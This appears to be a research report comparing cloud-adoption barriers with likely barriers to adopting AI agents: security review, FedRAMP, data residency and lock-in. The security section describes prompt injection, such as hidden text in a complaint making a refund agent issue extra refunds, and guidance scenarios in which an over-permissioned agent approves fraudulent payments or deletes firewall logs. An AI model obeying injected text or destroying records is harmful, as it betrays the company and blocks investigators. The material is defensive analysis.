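
### How strong is the evidence for each barrier?

This ranking orders barriers by how well the evidence shows that they held companies back, not by how often managers named them. The study counts come from Wulf and colleagues. The ranking excludes doubts about whether the cloud would be worthwhile, since they are not a friction.

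1. Security and loss of control have moderately strong evidence. Besides the results on security, fear of losing control lowered adoption in all ten studies that examined it. The size of the effect is unknown, and so is the length of any delay.
2. Lack of knowledge and skills has moderate evidence. Stronger IT capabilities inside the company went with more adoption in 19 of 31 studies. Only two studies looked at the supply of skilled IT staff on the labour market, and just one of them found an effect.
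3. Old systems and integration have moderate evidence as a limit on pace and weak evidence as a reason to stay out. Technically unusual systems were less likely to move in 10 of 14 studies, and a good fit with existing systems and practices helped in 11 of 18.
4. Data residency and other legal rules have mixed evidence. Ties to a particular location lowered adoption in seven of ten studies but raised it in two, which Wulf and colleagues connect to vendors that could store data in the country. Pressure from laws and other outside bodies raised adoption in four studies, lowered it in three and had no effect in seven. Such averages could easily hide a ceiling that applies only to, say, banks.
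5. Vendor lock-in has weak evidence. Apart from the marginal result for portability, switching costs lowered adoption in four of six studies. The case may be somewhat better than this, because Wulf and colleagues count growing dependence on a provider as part of loss of control.
6. Procurement has almost no evidence either way. It was not a leading barrier in any of the 11 industry surveys, and none of the factors in the vote count measures how long a purchase took. Purchasing may have been quick, or researchers may just not have asked.

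## Will security review delay agents?

Security review will probably delay the first use of agents less than it delayed cloud migration, because most large companies have already approved the providers that serve the models. It is more likely to cause delays later, when companies expand what their agents are allowed to do. An agent that can send payments is a bigger risk than one that can only read orders, so a careful reviewer will look again at each expansion.

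### How a company reviews a cloud supplier

Suppose a shop wants to move its customer records to a cloud provider. Its security team first sends the provider a questionnaire about who can see the data, how the provider encrypts it, how soon the provider would report a break-in, and what happens to the data when the contract ends. Some questionnaires have hundreds of questions, and every customer's version is slightly different.

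The team then asks for proof from an outside auditor, usually a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the provider's security controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks the provider against it and issues a certificate for three years, with smaller audits in between. Both documents apply only to the services they list, so they may not cover an AI product the provider adds later.

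Next, the provider and the shop divide the security duties. The provider secures the buildings, machines and network, while the shop decides who gets an account and what each account can open. If an employee accidentally makes the customer records public, the provider's certificate does not cover the mistake.

Finally, the head of security or the manager responsible for the application accepts the remaining risk and signs off, perhaps on the condition that the shop keeps card numbers out of the cloud for the first year.

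The questionnaire and the audit cover the provider, so a company can do them once and update them occasionally. The division of duties and the sign-off are specific to each application, so these parts of the review can slow every step of a migration.

### What FedRAMP shows about time and cost

Companies rarely publish how long their security reviews take, but there are figures for FedRAMP, the programme the US government started in 2011 to vet cloud services for its agencies. On its traditional route, a provider documents its controls, an outside assessor tests them, and a sponsoring federal agency reviews the results. Other agencies can then reuse this documentation and the test results, though each still decides for itself whether to use the service.

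Providers taking this route often waited 12 to 18 months for authorisation, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reports that preparing the documents, finding a sponsor and waiting for review often took years. A blog post, *FedRAMP History and the Road to 20x*, puts the typical cost at $1 million to $3 million and says that the paperwork could run to thousands of pages. The cost range is only a rough guide, but even a figure close to it would have put off many small providers. Finding a sponsor was another obstacle, because a provider had to interest an agency in a product that the agency could not yet use.

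In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a new authorisation route called 20x, which relies more on automated checks and needs no sponsor. In the first pilot, according to FedRAMP, the provider and its assessor submit a package, and if it qualifies, the service is publicly listed as "in process". The provider then fixes what is missing and submits a final version. FedRAMP's reviewers question the provider and its assessor and take them through a simulated emergency. A service that passes receives a twelve-month authorisation at the "Low" level, meant for data whose loss would do limited harm, and monitoring continues after that.

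Secureframe reports that the new route had cut the average time to five weeks by July 2025. That is much shorter than 12 to 18 months, but the comparison overstates the improvement because the average covers only a handful of services at the lowest level. The General Services Administration, the agency that houses FedRAMP, had counted four authorisations from the pilot at that point (GSA (2025)).

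The old route sped up too. GSA counted 114 authorisations in the first ten months of the 2025 fiscal year, more than double the number for all of 2024. FedRAMP (2025) gives 118, presumably because it includes the four from the pilot. It also reports that providers submitted only 69 packages on the old route during the same ten months. If the counts are comparable, at least 45 of the 114 authorisations went to packages submitted in earlier years, so part of the long wait was time spent in a queue, which FedRAMP could shorten without making its checks less thorough.

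AI products got further help in August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would give priority to conversational AI services for everyday use by federal workers. A provider no longer needs a sponsor, but to get priority its service must already be in demand within the government, be on GSA's purchasing schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* says that sales prospects do not count as demand, so a provider must already have government customers. This explains why only a few services have qualified.

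The 20x pilot has since become a permanent part of the programme. Rules for 2026 introduced several classes of certification, and providers with the older "FedRAMP Ready" label had until 17 November 2026 to convert it to the new Class A, according to Secureframe. The reform makes it quicker to approve an AI service, but agencies must still decide what the service may do in their systems. That decision is easier for a chatbot that drafts letters than for an agent that changes benefit records.

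FedRAMP also suggests that a one-off review could explain only a little of the cloud's slow adoption, because even an 18-month wait is short compared with two decades. If every company had waited that long and then migrated freely, the public cloud's share of applications would be far above the 27% that Goldman Sachs's CIOs reported in May 2026. So if security was as important a barrier as the adoption studies suggest, it must have slowed migration mostly through repeated reviews or by keeping some applications out of the cloud altogether.

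### Why certificates helped

A certificate saves work because many buyers can rely on the same audit. Suppose a full check of a provider takes a buyer 20 working days, and reading an auditor's report takes two. For 1,000 buyers, the total falls from 20,000 days to 2,000, plus the time spent on the audit. FedRAMP applies the same idea to government. If an authorisation costs $2 million and twenty agencies use it, the cost is $100,000 per agency.

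An audit that satisfies thousands of private customers may still not suit a buyer with its own rules. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* notes that no participant in the pilot was interested in reusing an existing assessment such as SOC 2.

Managers still worry about the cloud, as shown by the reasons Foundry's respondents gave for moving workloads back out of it. But the worry seems much less likely to stop a purchase than it once was, since 85% of large EU firms now pay for some cloud service. Certificates probably contributed to this change, as did experience with the cloud and the fact that a large provider can afford more security specialists than most of its customers. The surveys don't show how much each of these mattered.

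### Which approvals carry over to agents

A company that already uses a large cloud provider can often rent a leading AI model from the same provider. Amazon offers Claude, Microsoft offers GPT models and Google offers Gemini. The table gives a rough judgement, based on how cloud reviews work, of how much the company's earlier approval of the provider helps. Individual contracts will differ.

| What the reviewer checks | Does the cloud approval carry over? |
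|---|---|
| The provider's buildings, network and staff | Yes |
| Contract, encryption and login system | Mostly, though AI services can have separate terms |
| The service that runs the model | Only if the provider's audit covers it |
| Agent software from another company | No, that company needs its own check |
| Connections to other tools and websites | No |
| What the agent may read and change | No |
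| How the agent reacts to attempts to mislead it | No |

The work listed in the first rows was a large part of approving the cloud, and a company that has already done it can skip most of it when approving an agent. A company that buys its agent from a start-up saves less because it has to check the start-up and perhaps the model's provider, although the start-up may have its own SOC 2 report.

Existing security methods also carry over to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks. An AI system is still software on a network and faces many of the same threats. But the guidance also warns that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents,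 and that the relevant standards are immature. Buyers can't yet rely on a certificate for an agent's behaviour as they do on SOC 2 for a data centre.

### What is new for the reviewer

An agent needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let it into other systems. The refund agent needs them for the email account, the sales system and the payment system. Often the easiest approach is to give the agent the same rights as the clerk it works for. But a clerk who can open every customer's record normally opens only those a task requires, and the shop relies on the clerk's judgement to leave the others alone. The guidance gives two examples of excessive rights: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of just the user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

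Agents can also follow instructions from the wrong person. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, a dishonest customer could add a line to the complaint about the kettle, in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to refund the last ten orders as well. An ordinary email program would display or store the line, but an agent might act on it. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an agent to download malicious software.

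The two problems are worse together. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. In another scenario, an agent that installs software updates is asked to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". Its permissions allow both, so it does both and destroys records that investigators might need.

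These cases are hypothetical, and the guidance does not estimate how common such attacks are. But they show that approving the provider isn't enough, because both could happen even if the provider's data centre were perfectly secure.

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026. Its main recommendations on access are that organisations should:

- give each agent its own identity, so that they can trace and withdraw its access separately;
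- grant only the rights that the current task needs, through credentials that expire when the task ends;
- check permissions at every request instead of once at the start;
- begin with limited access and widen it as the agent proves reliable.

The agencies go further in their introduction, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the refund agent, which handles money and customer data. It would also limit adoption at least until security practices and standards mature, and the guidance gives no date for that. But companies are free to ignore the advice. The same document also explains how to control high-stakes actions, with approval from several agents and a person, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. In practice, the advice may give more support to a security team that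 already wants to reject an agent.

### When every permission needs a review

Software can check an agent's permissions at every request in a fraction of a second. A person takes longer to decide whether the agent should get a new permission. The shop might let its agent read orders in January, write to customers in March and pay refunds under $50 in June. If each decision takes a month, the agent spends three of its first six months waiting, even though the shop approved the provider years ago.

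The large companies surveyed for IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey. That implies they had about 1,200 each, on average, in early 2026 and expected to add about 460 over the following year or so. IBM counts any AI-enabled system that carries out multi-step actions with limited human intervention as an agent, so some of these are probably closer to fixed automation.

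If a reviewer needs three days for each new agent and one day a year for permission changes to each of the 1,661 agents, the work takes about 3,000 days a year, or 14 full-time reviewers. A company with so many agents could probably afford that. If each new agent took 30 days, the company would need about 70 reviewers. Whether security review seriously slows the adoption of agents therefore depends heavily on whether companies can make most reviews short.

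Some companies already sort their projects by risk to speed up security review. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Bradesco does this. The bank classifies each project by whether it uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination has its own risk level and set of controls, so a project that resembles an earlier one doesn't need a fresh debate. The consultancy EY has three levels of internal review, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Ideas with a clear business case that meet EY's security, ethics and compliance rules go through a fast track, with quarterly checks afterwards. Within one company, these schemes do some of what certificates did across the market.

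IBM reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems run 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance. IBM sells such systems, and running many agents may well be what leads companies to build in controls, because a company with thousands of agents has little choice but to automate them. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that strict control and wide use are incompatible.

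### Surveys of governance reviews

EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (November 2026) presented two surveys together, one from IBM and one from OneTrust, which sells software for managing AI risk. The surveys measured different things, though it is easy to mistake them for evidence of the same delay.

The IBM survey is older than the coverage suggests. IBM (2026) and its partner Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and regions between January and April, and IBM published the results in June. 77% said that AI adoption was outpacing their organisation's ability to govern it, and 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Only 11% felt fully prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year. These executives describe companies that are adopting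 AI without waiting for governance. The survey's best evidence of delay is that 59% named security and compliance concerns as a top barrier to using more agents. This is a stated barrier, of a kind that respondents to cloud surveys also reported.

OneTrust and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior business decision-makers in June and July 2026, at organisations in eight markets with revenue of at least $100 million. EconoTimes reports that 96% had seen governance requirements slow or complicate at least one AI initiative in the previous year. Because one affected initiative is enough to count, the figure could be this high even if most initiatives were unaffected. If each initiative had a 15% chance of being slowed or complicated, a company with 20 initiatives would have a 96% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.85²⁰). "Complicated" could also mean one extra form, and the figure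 doesn't measure how long a typical delay lasted.

*Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, agentic workflows were the type of AI project that reviews most often slowed, paused or complicated. This fits the argument that agents raise new questions for reviewers, although it may partly reflect how many companies are now trying agents.

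The work also seems to be growing. In a survey of 1,250 governance executives a year earlier, organisations were spending almost 40% more time on AI risk than the year before, according to OneTrust's *Organizations Are Spending Almost 40% More Time on AI Risk YoY* (2025). If review teams don't grow as fast as their workload, a queue will form, as it did at FedRAMP. Both OneTrust and Zapier, an automation company, benefit from that conclusion. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* calls governance the biggest barrier to AI across an organisation, based on 200 respondents.

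### Companies that deploy first and review later

A review delays deployment only if the company waits for it, and many companies don't. In an EY survey of 202 senior AI executives, 98% said their organisation had a formal policy on AI governance, but 47% said their organisation had bypassed the governance process for an urgent deployment, EconoTimes reports. In OneTrust's survey, 40% of all respondents said their organisation encouraged the use of agents while controls were still developing, and another 47% said it encouraged them with controls in place.

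Technology companies seem to go furthest in running AI projects without review. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, who reported that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. In the same poll, 85% said their organisation put speed to market first and managed risks along the way. The other option was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", which hardly any company would claim to practise, so the 85% is weak evidence of how many skip an ordinary review.

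*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Of these, 45% ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. Yet 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects. More than half said their AI systems could already act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. This finding includes 56% for robotic process automation, which is mostly fixed automation, so the finding isn't good evidence that companies have given agents the same freedom.

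Long waits for review can lead teams to skip it. Markovic describes interviews by AWS with 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. AWS has an interest in faster approval because it sells the services these teams would use, but the incentive to skip review is plausible. That incentive is stronger for agents than it was for migration, because moving an old application took months and a month's review added relatively little.

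The evidence that companies deploy first is therefore good enough to reject the idea that security review will keep most of them from starting with agents. It is weaker for agents with access to payments or sensitive records, because none of these surveys separates them from agents that only summarise documents. For a low-risk agent from an approved provider, a delay of weeks or a few months seems more likely than the 12 to 18 months that the old FedRAMP process took. Reviews of agents with wider powers could easily take longer, particularly in banks and government.

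Companies that skip a security review may also have to do that work later. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 46% of those that had deployed or expanded AI quickly reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. A company that no longer knows what its agents can access has to find out before it can safely give them more access. In EY's poll of technology companies, half of respondents said their head of AI governance could halt even a revenue-generating project without asking the board or chief executive, so a review can still stop an agent already in production.

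## Will data residency rules delay agents?

Most companies in the US and the EU can already run an agent without sending its data to a model on another continent, so data residency rules will probably delay them only briefly. The rules are a bigger obstacle in countries where AI providers store data but don't run their models and for buyers who want every new model as soon as it comes out.

### Storage, processing and legal access

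Suppose the shop with the refund agent is in Germany and keeps its customer records in an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt. Someone who asks whether the data "stays in Europe" could mean any of three things:

- Storage is where the data sits when nobody is using it, in this case Frankfurt.
- Processing is where a computer works on the data. The model that reads the customer's email could run in Virginia, even though the database never leaves Frankfurt.
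- Legal access concerns which governments can force someone to hand the data over. Amazon is an American company, so a US court may be able to demand data that it holds in Frankfurt.

Most cloud applications run in the same data centre as their database, so a company that chose a region for storage usually got processing there too. Agents often process data in a different region, because the model runs wherever its provider has enough of the right chips.

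### The laws that cloud buyers faced

Since 1995 the EU has generally prohibited exports of personal data, except for necessary transfers and transfers to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. The Commission has found US protection adequate three times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the campaign group noyb. The EU's highest court annulled the first two decisions after challenges by noyb's Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer. It annulled the second, the Privacy Shield, in 2020 (Schrems II) because of US surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies against them.

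Many companies then relied on standard contractual clauses, which are data protection terms the Commission has approved for contracts with foreign firms. They also had to check whether the destination country's laws undermined the clauses. A third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, began in 2023. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that it had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026.

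The new framework may not last either. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), but an appeal is pending. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework, without cause. noyb argues that the framework has collapsed as a result, because EU law requires an independent enforcer. Duball reports that US and EU officials disagree with noyb, and that the European Commission's representative pointed out that the ruling doesn't affect the other legal tools for transfers. If an EU court annuls the framework, companies will probably fall back on contractual clauses, as they did in 2020. That would mean more legal work for companies whose agents send personal data to the US, but it probably wouldn't stop them from sending it.

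The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a valid order demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the data is stored in another country. Moving data from Virginia to Frankfurt therefore doesn't put it out of their reach.

Since September 2015, Russia's Federal Law 242-FZ has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside Russia. In 2016 the authorities blocked LinkedIn for not complying. Under such a law, companies cannot keep the main copy of the data in a cloud that has no data centre in the country.

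### How much these laws delayed the cloud

Cloud providers responded by opening data centres in more countries and limiting the data that left them. In January 2023, two and a half years after Schrems II, Microsoft launched the first phase of its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep European customers' data mostly within the EU and a few neighbouring countries. Some transfers continued for performance and security reasons, according to BSD Insight's *Empowering Europe* (2025), which reproduces a Microsoft FAQ.

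Providers have since added sovereign clouds, which give the customer's country or region more control over how the service runs. Amazon promises "operational independence" for its version in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article Amazon sponsored. Microsoft is introducing oversight by a European partner when its engineers need access, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). These measures make it harder for foreign staff to reach the data, but they may not settle the question of legal access because the parent companies are still American.

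It is hard to show that residency rules delayed the average company much. The share of EU firms paying for cloud services has grown slightly faster since 2023, when the new framework replaced the Privacy Shield. Legal uncertainty may have held some firms back before then, but the change is small and could have other causes. Most of the other evidence is what companies say held them back. The rules probably delayed the migration of certain kinds of data in certain countries much more than they delayed firms in general.

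### A refund that crosses borders

An agent can send personal data abroad at almost every step, even if the company's database stays where it is. Suppose the German shop leaves its AI provider's settings at their defaults:

1. The agent copies the customer's name, email and order into a prompt, the text that it sends to the model.
2. The model processes the prompt. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* lists the US, Europe, Asia and Australia as places where it may send business customers' requests by default. Google Cloud has "global endpoints", web addresses that can pass a request to any of its locations, and gives no residency guarantee for them.
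3. The agent uses tools, perhaps a courier's tracking system and a message to a colleague on Slack. These services handle the data on their own machines. Anthropic warns that its setting for US-only processing doesn't change where they do so.
4. The provider keeps logs. OpenAI stores them for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and they may contain prompts and responses.
5. The agent saves a note for next time, such as that this customer has already had two refunds. If the shop uses Anthropic's service for hosting agents, Anthropic stores these memories, and the US is the only storage location listed in Anthropic's *Data residency*.

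The agent sends a new request to the model after each tool call, so a single task can involve many transfers. According to *Codex CLI in Europe* (Vaughan, 2026), a session with OpenAI's coding agent can generate dozens of requests, and each one that reaches a US server counts as a cross-border transfer under EU law. The shop can make these transfers legally with suitable contracts, but it may not realise it needs those contracts, because its database is still in Frankfurt.

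Better settings close only some of these gaps. ChatGPT's business customers can choose to have their data processed in their region, but this covers only the work done on the specialised chips that run the model. Other steps, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF, may still happen outside the region, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*.

### What AI providers offer

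The table shows the options listed in providers' documentation in late 2026 for business customers who build their own agents. An API is the interface through which a company's software uses a model. The details on using Claude through other companies come from Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

| Service | Where customers can keep storage | Where they can keep processing |
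|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Ten regions, including the US, Europe, the UK, Japan and India | US, Europe, United Arab Emirates |
| Anthropic's own API | US | US |
| Claude through Amazon | US, Canada, Europe, Asia-Pacific | The same |
| Claude through Google | US, Europe, Asia-Pacific | The same |
| Claude through Microsoft | US (Europe "coming soon") | The same |
| Gemini through Google | The location the customer chooses | US, EU and some single countries, depending on the model |

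OpenAI offers storage but not processing in seven of its ten data residency regions. A bank in Tokyo, for example, can store its chat records in Japan, but the model may process them elsewhere. In the Emirates, OpenAI lists only three models for regional processing. OpenAI must also approve a customer for stricter log controls before that customer can use any region outside the US. Its Agents interface, which keeps an agent's data until the customer deletes it, is not on its list of 26 services that support residency. A developer can build an agent on a listed interface instead, though presumably with more work.

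A European company that wants Claude to run in Europe can't use Anthropic's API and has to go through Amazon or Google. When Claude became generally available on Microsoft's Foundry platform, InfoQ (2026) concluded that this changed little for European companies subject to privacy, financial or health rules, because they couldn't be sure processing would stay in Europe.

The price of data residency is unlikely to stop many buyers. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional service on its newer models, and Anthropic charges 10% more for US-only processing. A company that spends €20,000 a year on models would pay an extra €2,000.

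Default settings may cause more trouble. When demand is high, Microsoft can move processing for its Copilot assistant from Europe to the US, Canada or Australia. This is the default for European customers who joined after 25 March 2026, though an administrator can switch it off. Copilot can also use Claude, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that the data then goes to Anthropic's servers, mostly in the US. In early 2026 Claude was off by default in the EU and the UK, but under Microsoft's later terms for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, it is on by default for new customers there.

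### Single countries and new models

Keeping data within the EU or the US is now fairly easy, but keeping it within a single country is much harder. AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a global organisation that wanted its engineers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but whose compliance team insisted that all processing happen in London. Amazon's staff hit a limitation in the newest interface and went back to an older one. Amazon's standard way of sharing capacity across Europe would not have met the requirement, because it can send London requests to EU countries, according to AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe*.

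Japan has a narrower choice of models. Hamamoto (2026), in *Vertex AI in the Tokyo Region*, checked Google's documentation in September 2026 and found that customers could use only seven of 37 Google models in Tokyo. Google promised processing in Japan for eight models or versions of models, but only five of these were also available in Tokyo. The promise covered the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for shorter prompts but not the one for very long documents. Google did not offer the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in any of its seven Asia-Pacific regions, or any version of Claude in Tokyo.

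Residency rules can also delay the adoption of each new model. *US Regions critical (not global endpoint)*, a post on Google's user forum, came from a customer that needed US processing and could not use Gemini 3.0 or 3.1 because Google offered them only through global endpoints. Another post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, came from a customer that had to keep processing in Canada. Google was about to retire its current model, and the customer did not know which newer model, if any, would run there. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is.

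The gaps may close fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) announced data storage in Europe in February 2025, and OpenAI added processing there for ChatGPT's business customers eleven months later. It probably helps that AI providers can often rent capacity in data centres that cloud companies have already built. But while chips are scarce, providers have a reason to run their newest models in only a few places.

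### Running a model in-house

A company can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. The shop's prompts, processing, logs and memory would then stay on those machines, and no AI provider would hold data that a US court could demand. Slack and the courier would still receive whatever the agent sends them.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest commercial models by some months. This lag should rarely matter for routine work such as refunds. It matters more for difficult programming, where a better model can finish tasks that an older one can't. Some governments may also refuse to use a Chinese model, even if no data goes to China.

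Cost is probably a bigger problem than quality. The shop would again have to own enough machines for its busiest hour, and if demand for the agent varied as much as in Armbrust and colleagues' example, the machines would be idle 40% of the time. The shop would also need staff who could run them.

One compromise is to rent open-weight models from Google Cloud, which can keep the processing for some of them in the US, the EU or Singapore, although legal access then becomes an issue again. Another is to run AI software on the customer's own hardware, which Microsoft now offers, according to Stanciuc.

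### The likely effect by sector

The judgements below rest on the laws and the providers' terms, not on measured delays.

| Buyer | Likely effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shops, manufacturers and most other private firms in the US and the EU | One-off delay | They need to choose a region, check the settings and sign the right contracts |
| Banks, insurers and hospitals | Pace limit | They have to check each new model, tool and country |
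| Ordinary government offices | Pace limit, with a ceiling for some records | They may not accept that a foreign state could demand the data |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Ceiling on ordinary commercial services | Secret data has to stay on isolated systems |
| Any firm that must process data in a country with few models | Ceiling on the missing models | It has to wait for the provider or run a model itself |

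Strict European institutions can adopt AI despite data residency rules. Anthropic names the European Parliament and Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages $1.7 trillion, among its customers. But Anthropic chooses which successes to publicize, and the Parliament used Claude on archive documents, which are probably less sensitive than patient records.

A sovereign cloud gives a government more control but may not offer the model it wants. In early 2026, Microsoft did not offer Claude in its government or sovereign clouds. An agency can still run an open-weight model on its own machines, so for most government work, these gaps limit the choice of model but don't prevent the use of agents.

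## Will fear of vendor lock-in delay agents?

Few companies will probably delay their first agents because they fear vendor lock-in. That fear seems to have affected how companies used the cloud more than whether they used it. Replacing the model inside an agent is also much easier than moving an application between clouds. The instructions, memory and connections that a company builds around the model are harder to move, but that difficulty comes after the company has started using agents.

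### How a cloud customer becomes locked in

Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier that is costly to leave. Suppose the shop with the refund agent has run its sales system on Amazon's cloud for five years. Several things now tie it to Amazon:

- Proprietary services: the shop's programmers built the system on Amazon's own database and messaging services. Microsoft and Google sell similar services, but with different features and commands, so a move means rewriting code.
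- Egress fees: cloud providers have traditionally charged customers for moving data out.
- Committed spend: the shop promised to spend a minimum amount over three years in return for a discount, and may owe the rest if it leaves early.
- Skills: its engineers know Amazon's tools and would be slower with anyone else's.

Software licences can also tie a company to one cloud. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. But the CMA concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that committed-spend deals, which give customers discounts for agreeing to spend a set amount, did not harm competition in their current form because rival providers could profitably match them.

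### What leaving costs

The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose the shop pays Amazon £300,000 a year, stores 100 terabytes of data, and waits until its spending commitment ends before it moves.

| Cost of moving | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | 100,000 gigabytes × £0.06 | £6,000 |
| Rewriting and testing | 4 engineers × 6 months × £8,000 | £192,000 |
| Paying for both clouds during the move | 3 months × £25,000 | £75,000 |
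| Retraining | 10 people × £2,000 | £20,000 |
| Total | | £293,000 |

If the new provider is 15% cheaper, the shop saves £45,000 a year and needs about 6.5 years to recover the cost of moving. Abolishing the egress fee would shorten that only to 6.4 years, while halving the rewriting work would shorten it to 4.4 years.

The egress fee in this example is a realistic 2% of the shop's annual bill. The CMA's *Appendix M* estimates that the average UK customer would pay no more than 5% of its annual cloud spending in each of three years to move all of its data once, or up to 10% if it paid everything in one year. These estimates use list prices, so customers with discounts would pay less, while the smallest customers would pay the largest share of their cloud spending.

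Customers also told the CMA that technical work was the bigger obstacle. According to the CMA's *Appendix O*, one customer's egress fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, and it said the main burden of switching was time and effort. Egress fees matter more to a company that runs one system across two clouds, because it has to keep copying data between them. One such customer estimated these fees at ten times what it would pay to switch.

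### Rules that make leaving cheaper

Amazon, Microsoft and Google began waiving egress fees for departing customers in 2024. Hogg and Bulla argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (2026) that the waivers have had little practical effect, partly because they apply only to customers who leave completely and quickly, while most companies move only some of their data, and slowly.

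That objection is weaker in the UK. Amazon and Microsoft agreed in March 2026 to waive the fees for at least 180 days, even for a customer that leaves only one service, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). In October the CMA found that both had dropped the fees but still had to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The regulator plans another update in spring 2027.

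The EU has gone further by making switching a legal right. Its Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). PYMNTS reports that providers can require at most two months' notice and must then typically complete the move within 30 days, so switching may take as little as three months. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

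The Data Act still leaves providers some ways to hold on to customers, such as proportionate penalties for ending a contract early. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* points out that it is also unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early at all, or can only demand the transfer of their data.

The EU may also narrow the switching rules. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It would exempt many custom-made services under contracts signed before 12 September 2025 but would still ban switching charges for them, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*. Member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

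None of these rules rewrites the shop's sales system. In the example, they remove £6,000 of the £293,000.

### Did the fear keep companies out of the cloud?

*Critical analysis of vendor lock-in and its impact on cloud computing migration* (Opara-Martins, Sahandi and Tian, 2016) surveyed 114 people, mainly at UK companies, and reported that as many as 71% said lock-in risks would deter their organisations from adopting more cloud services. The detailed results are much weaker, since 71% answered "possibly yes" and only 9% answered "definitely yes". Another 11% were unsure and 9% said no.

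The questionnaire, reproduced in Opara-Martins, may also have encouraged people to say yes when asked whether lock-in deterred them. Every page carried the title *Understanding How Vendor Lock-In Impacts on Adoption of Cloud Computing*. Just before that question, the questionnaire defined lock-in as a situation in which customers can't easily leave "without substantial costs and/or inconvenience". The survey was aimed at cloud providers and advisers as well as buyers.

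Other answers in the same survey suggest that lock-in was a secondary worry. When respondents chose the greatest barriers from a list, 35% picked over-dependence on a single provider and 63% picked security. When asked how to reduce the risk of lock-in, only 8% chose including it in the initial risk assessment. About half of the organisations surveyed already used the cloud.

There is better evidence that lock-in exists than that fear of it delayed cloud adoption. The CMA found that less than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. Several customers told the regulator they were satisfied with their provider, but many thought the costs of switching outweighed the benefits. Yet UK spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30% a year from 2020 to 2024. Existing customers probably account for much of this growth, so some companies may still have stayed away. But together with Phaphoom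 and colleagues' marginal result for portability, this growth makes a large delay unlikely.

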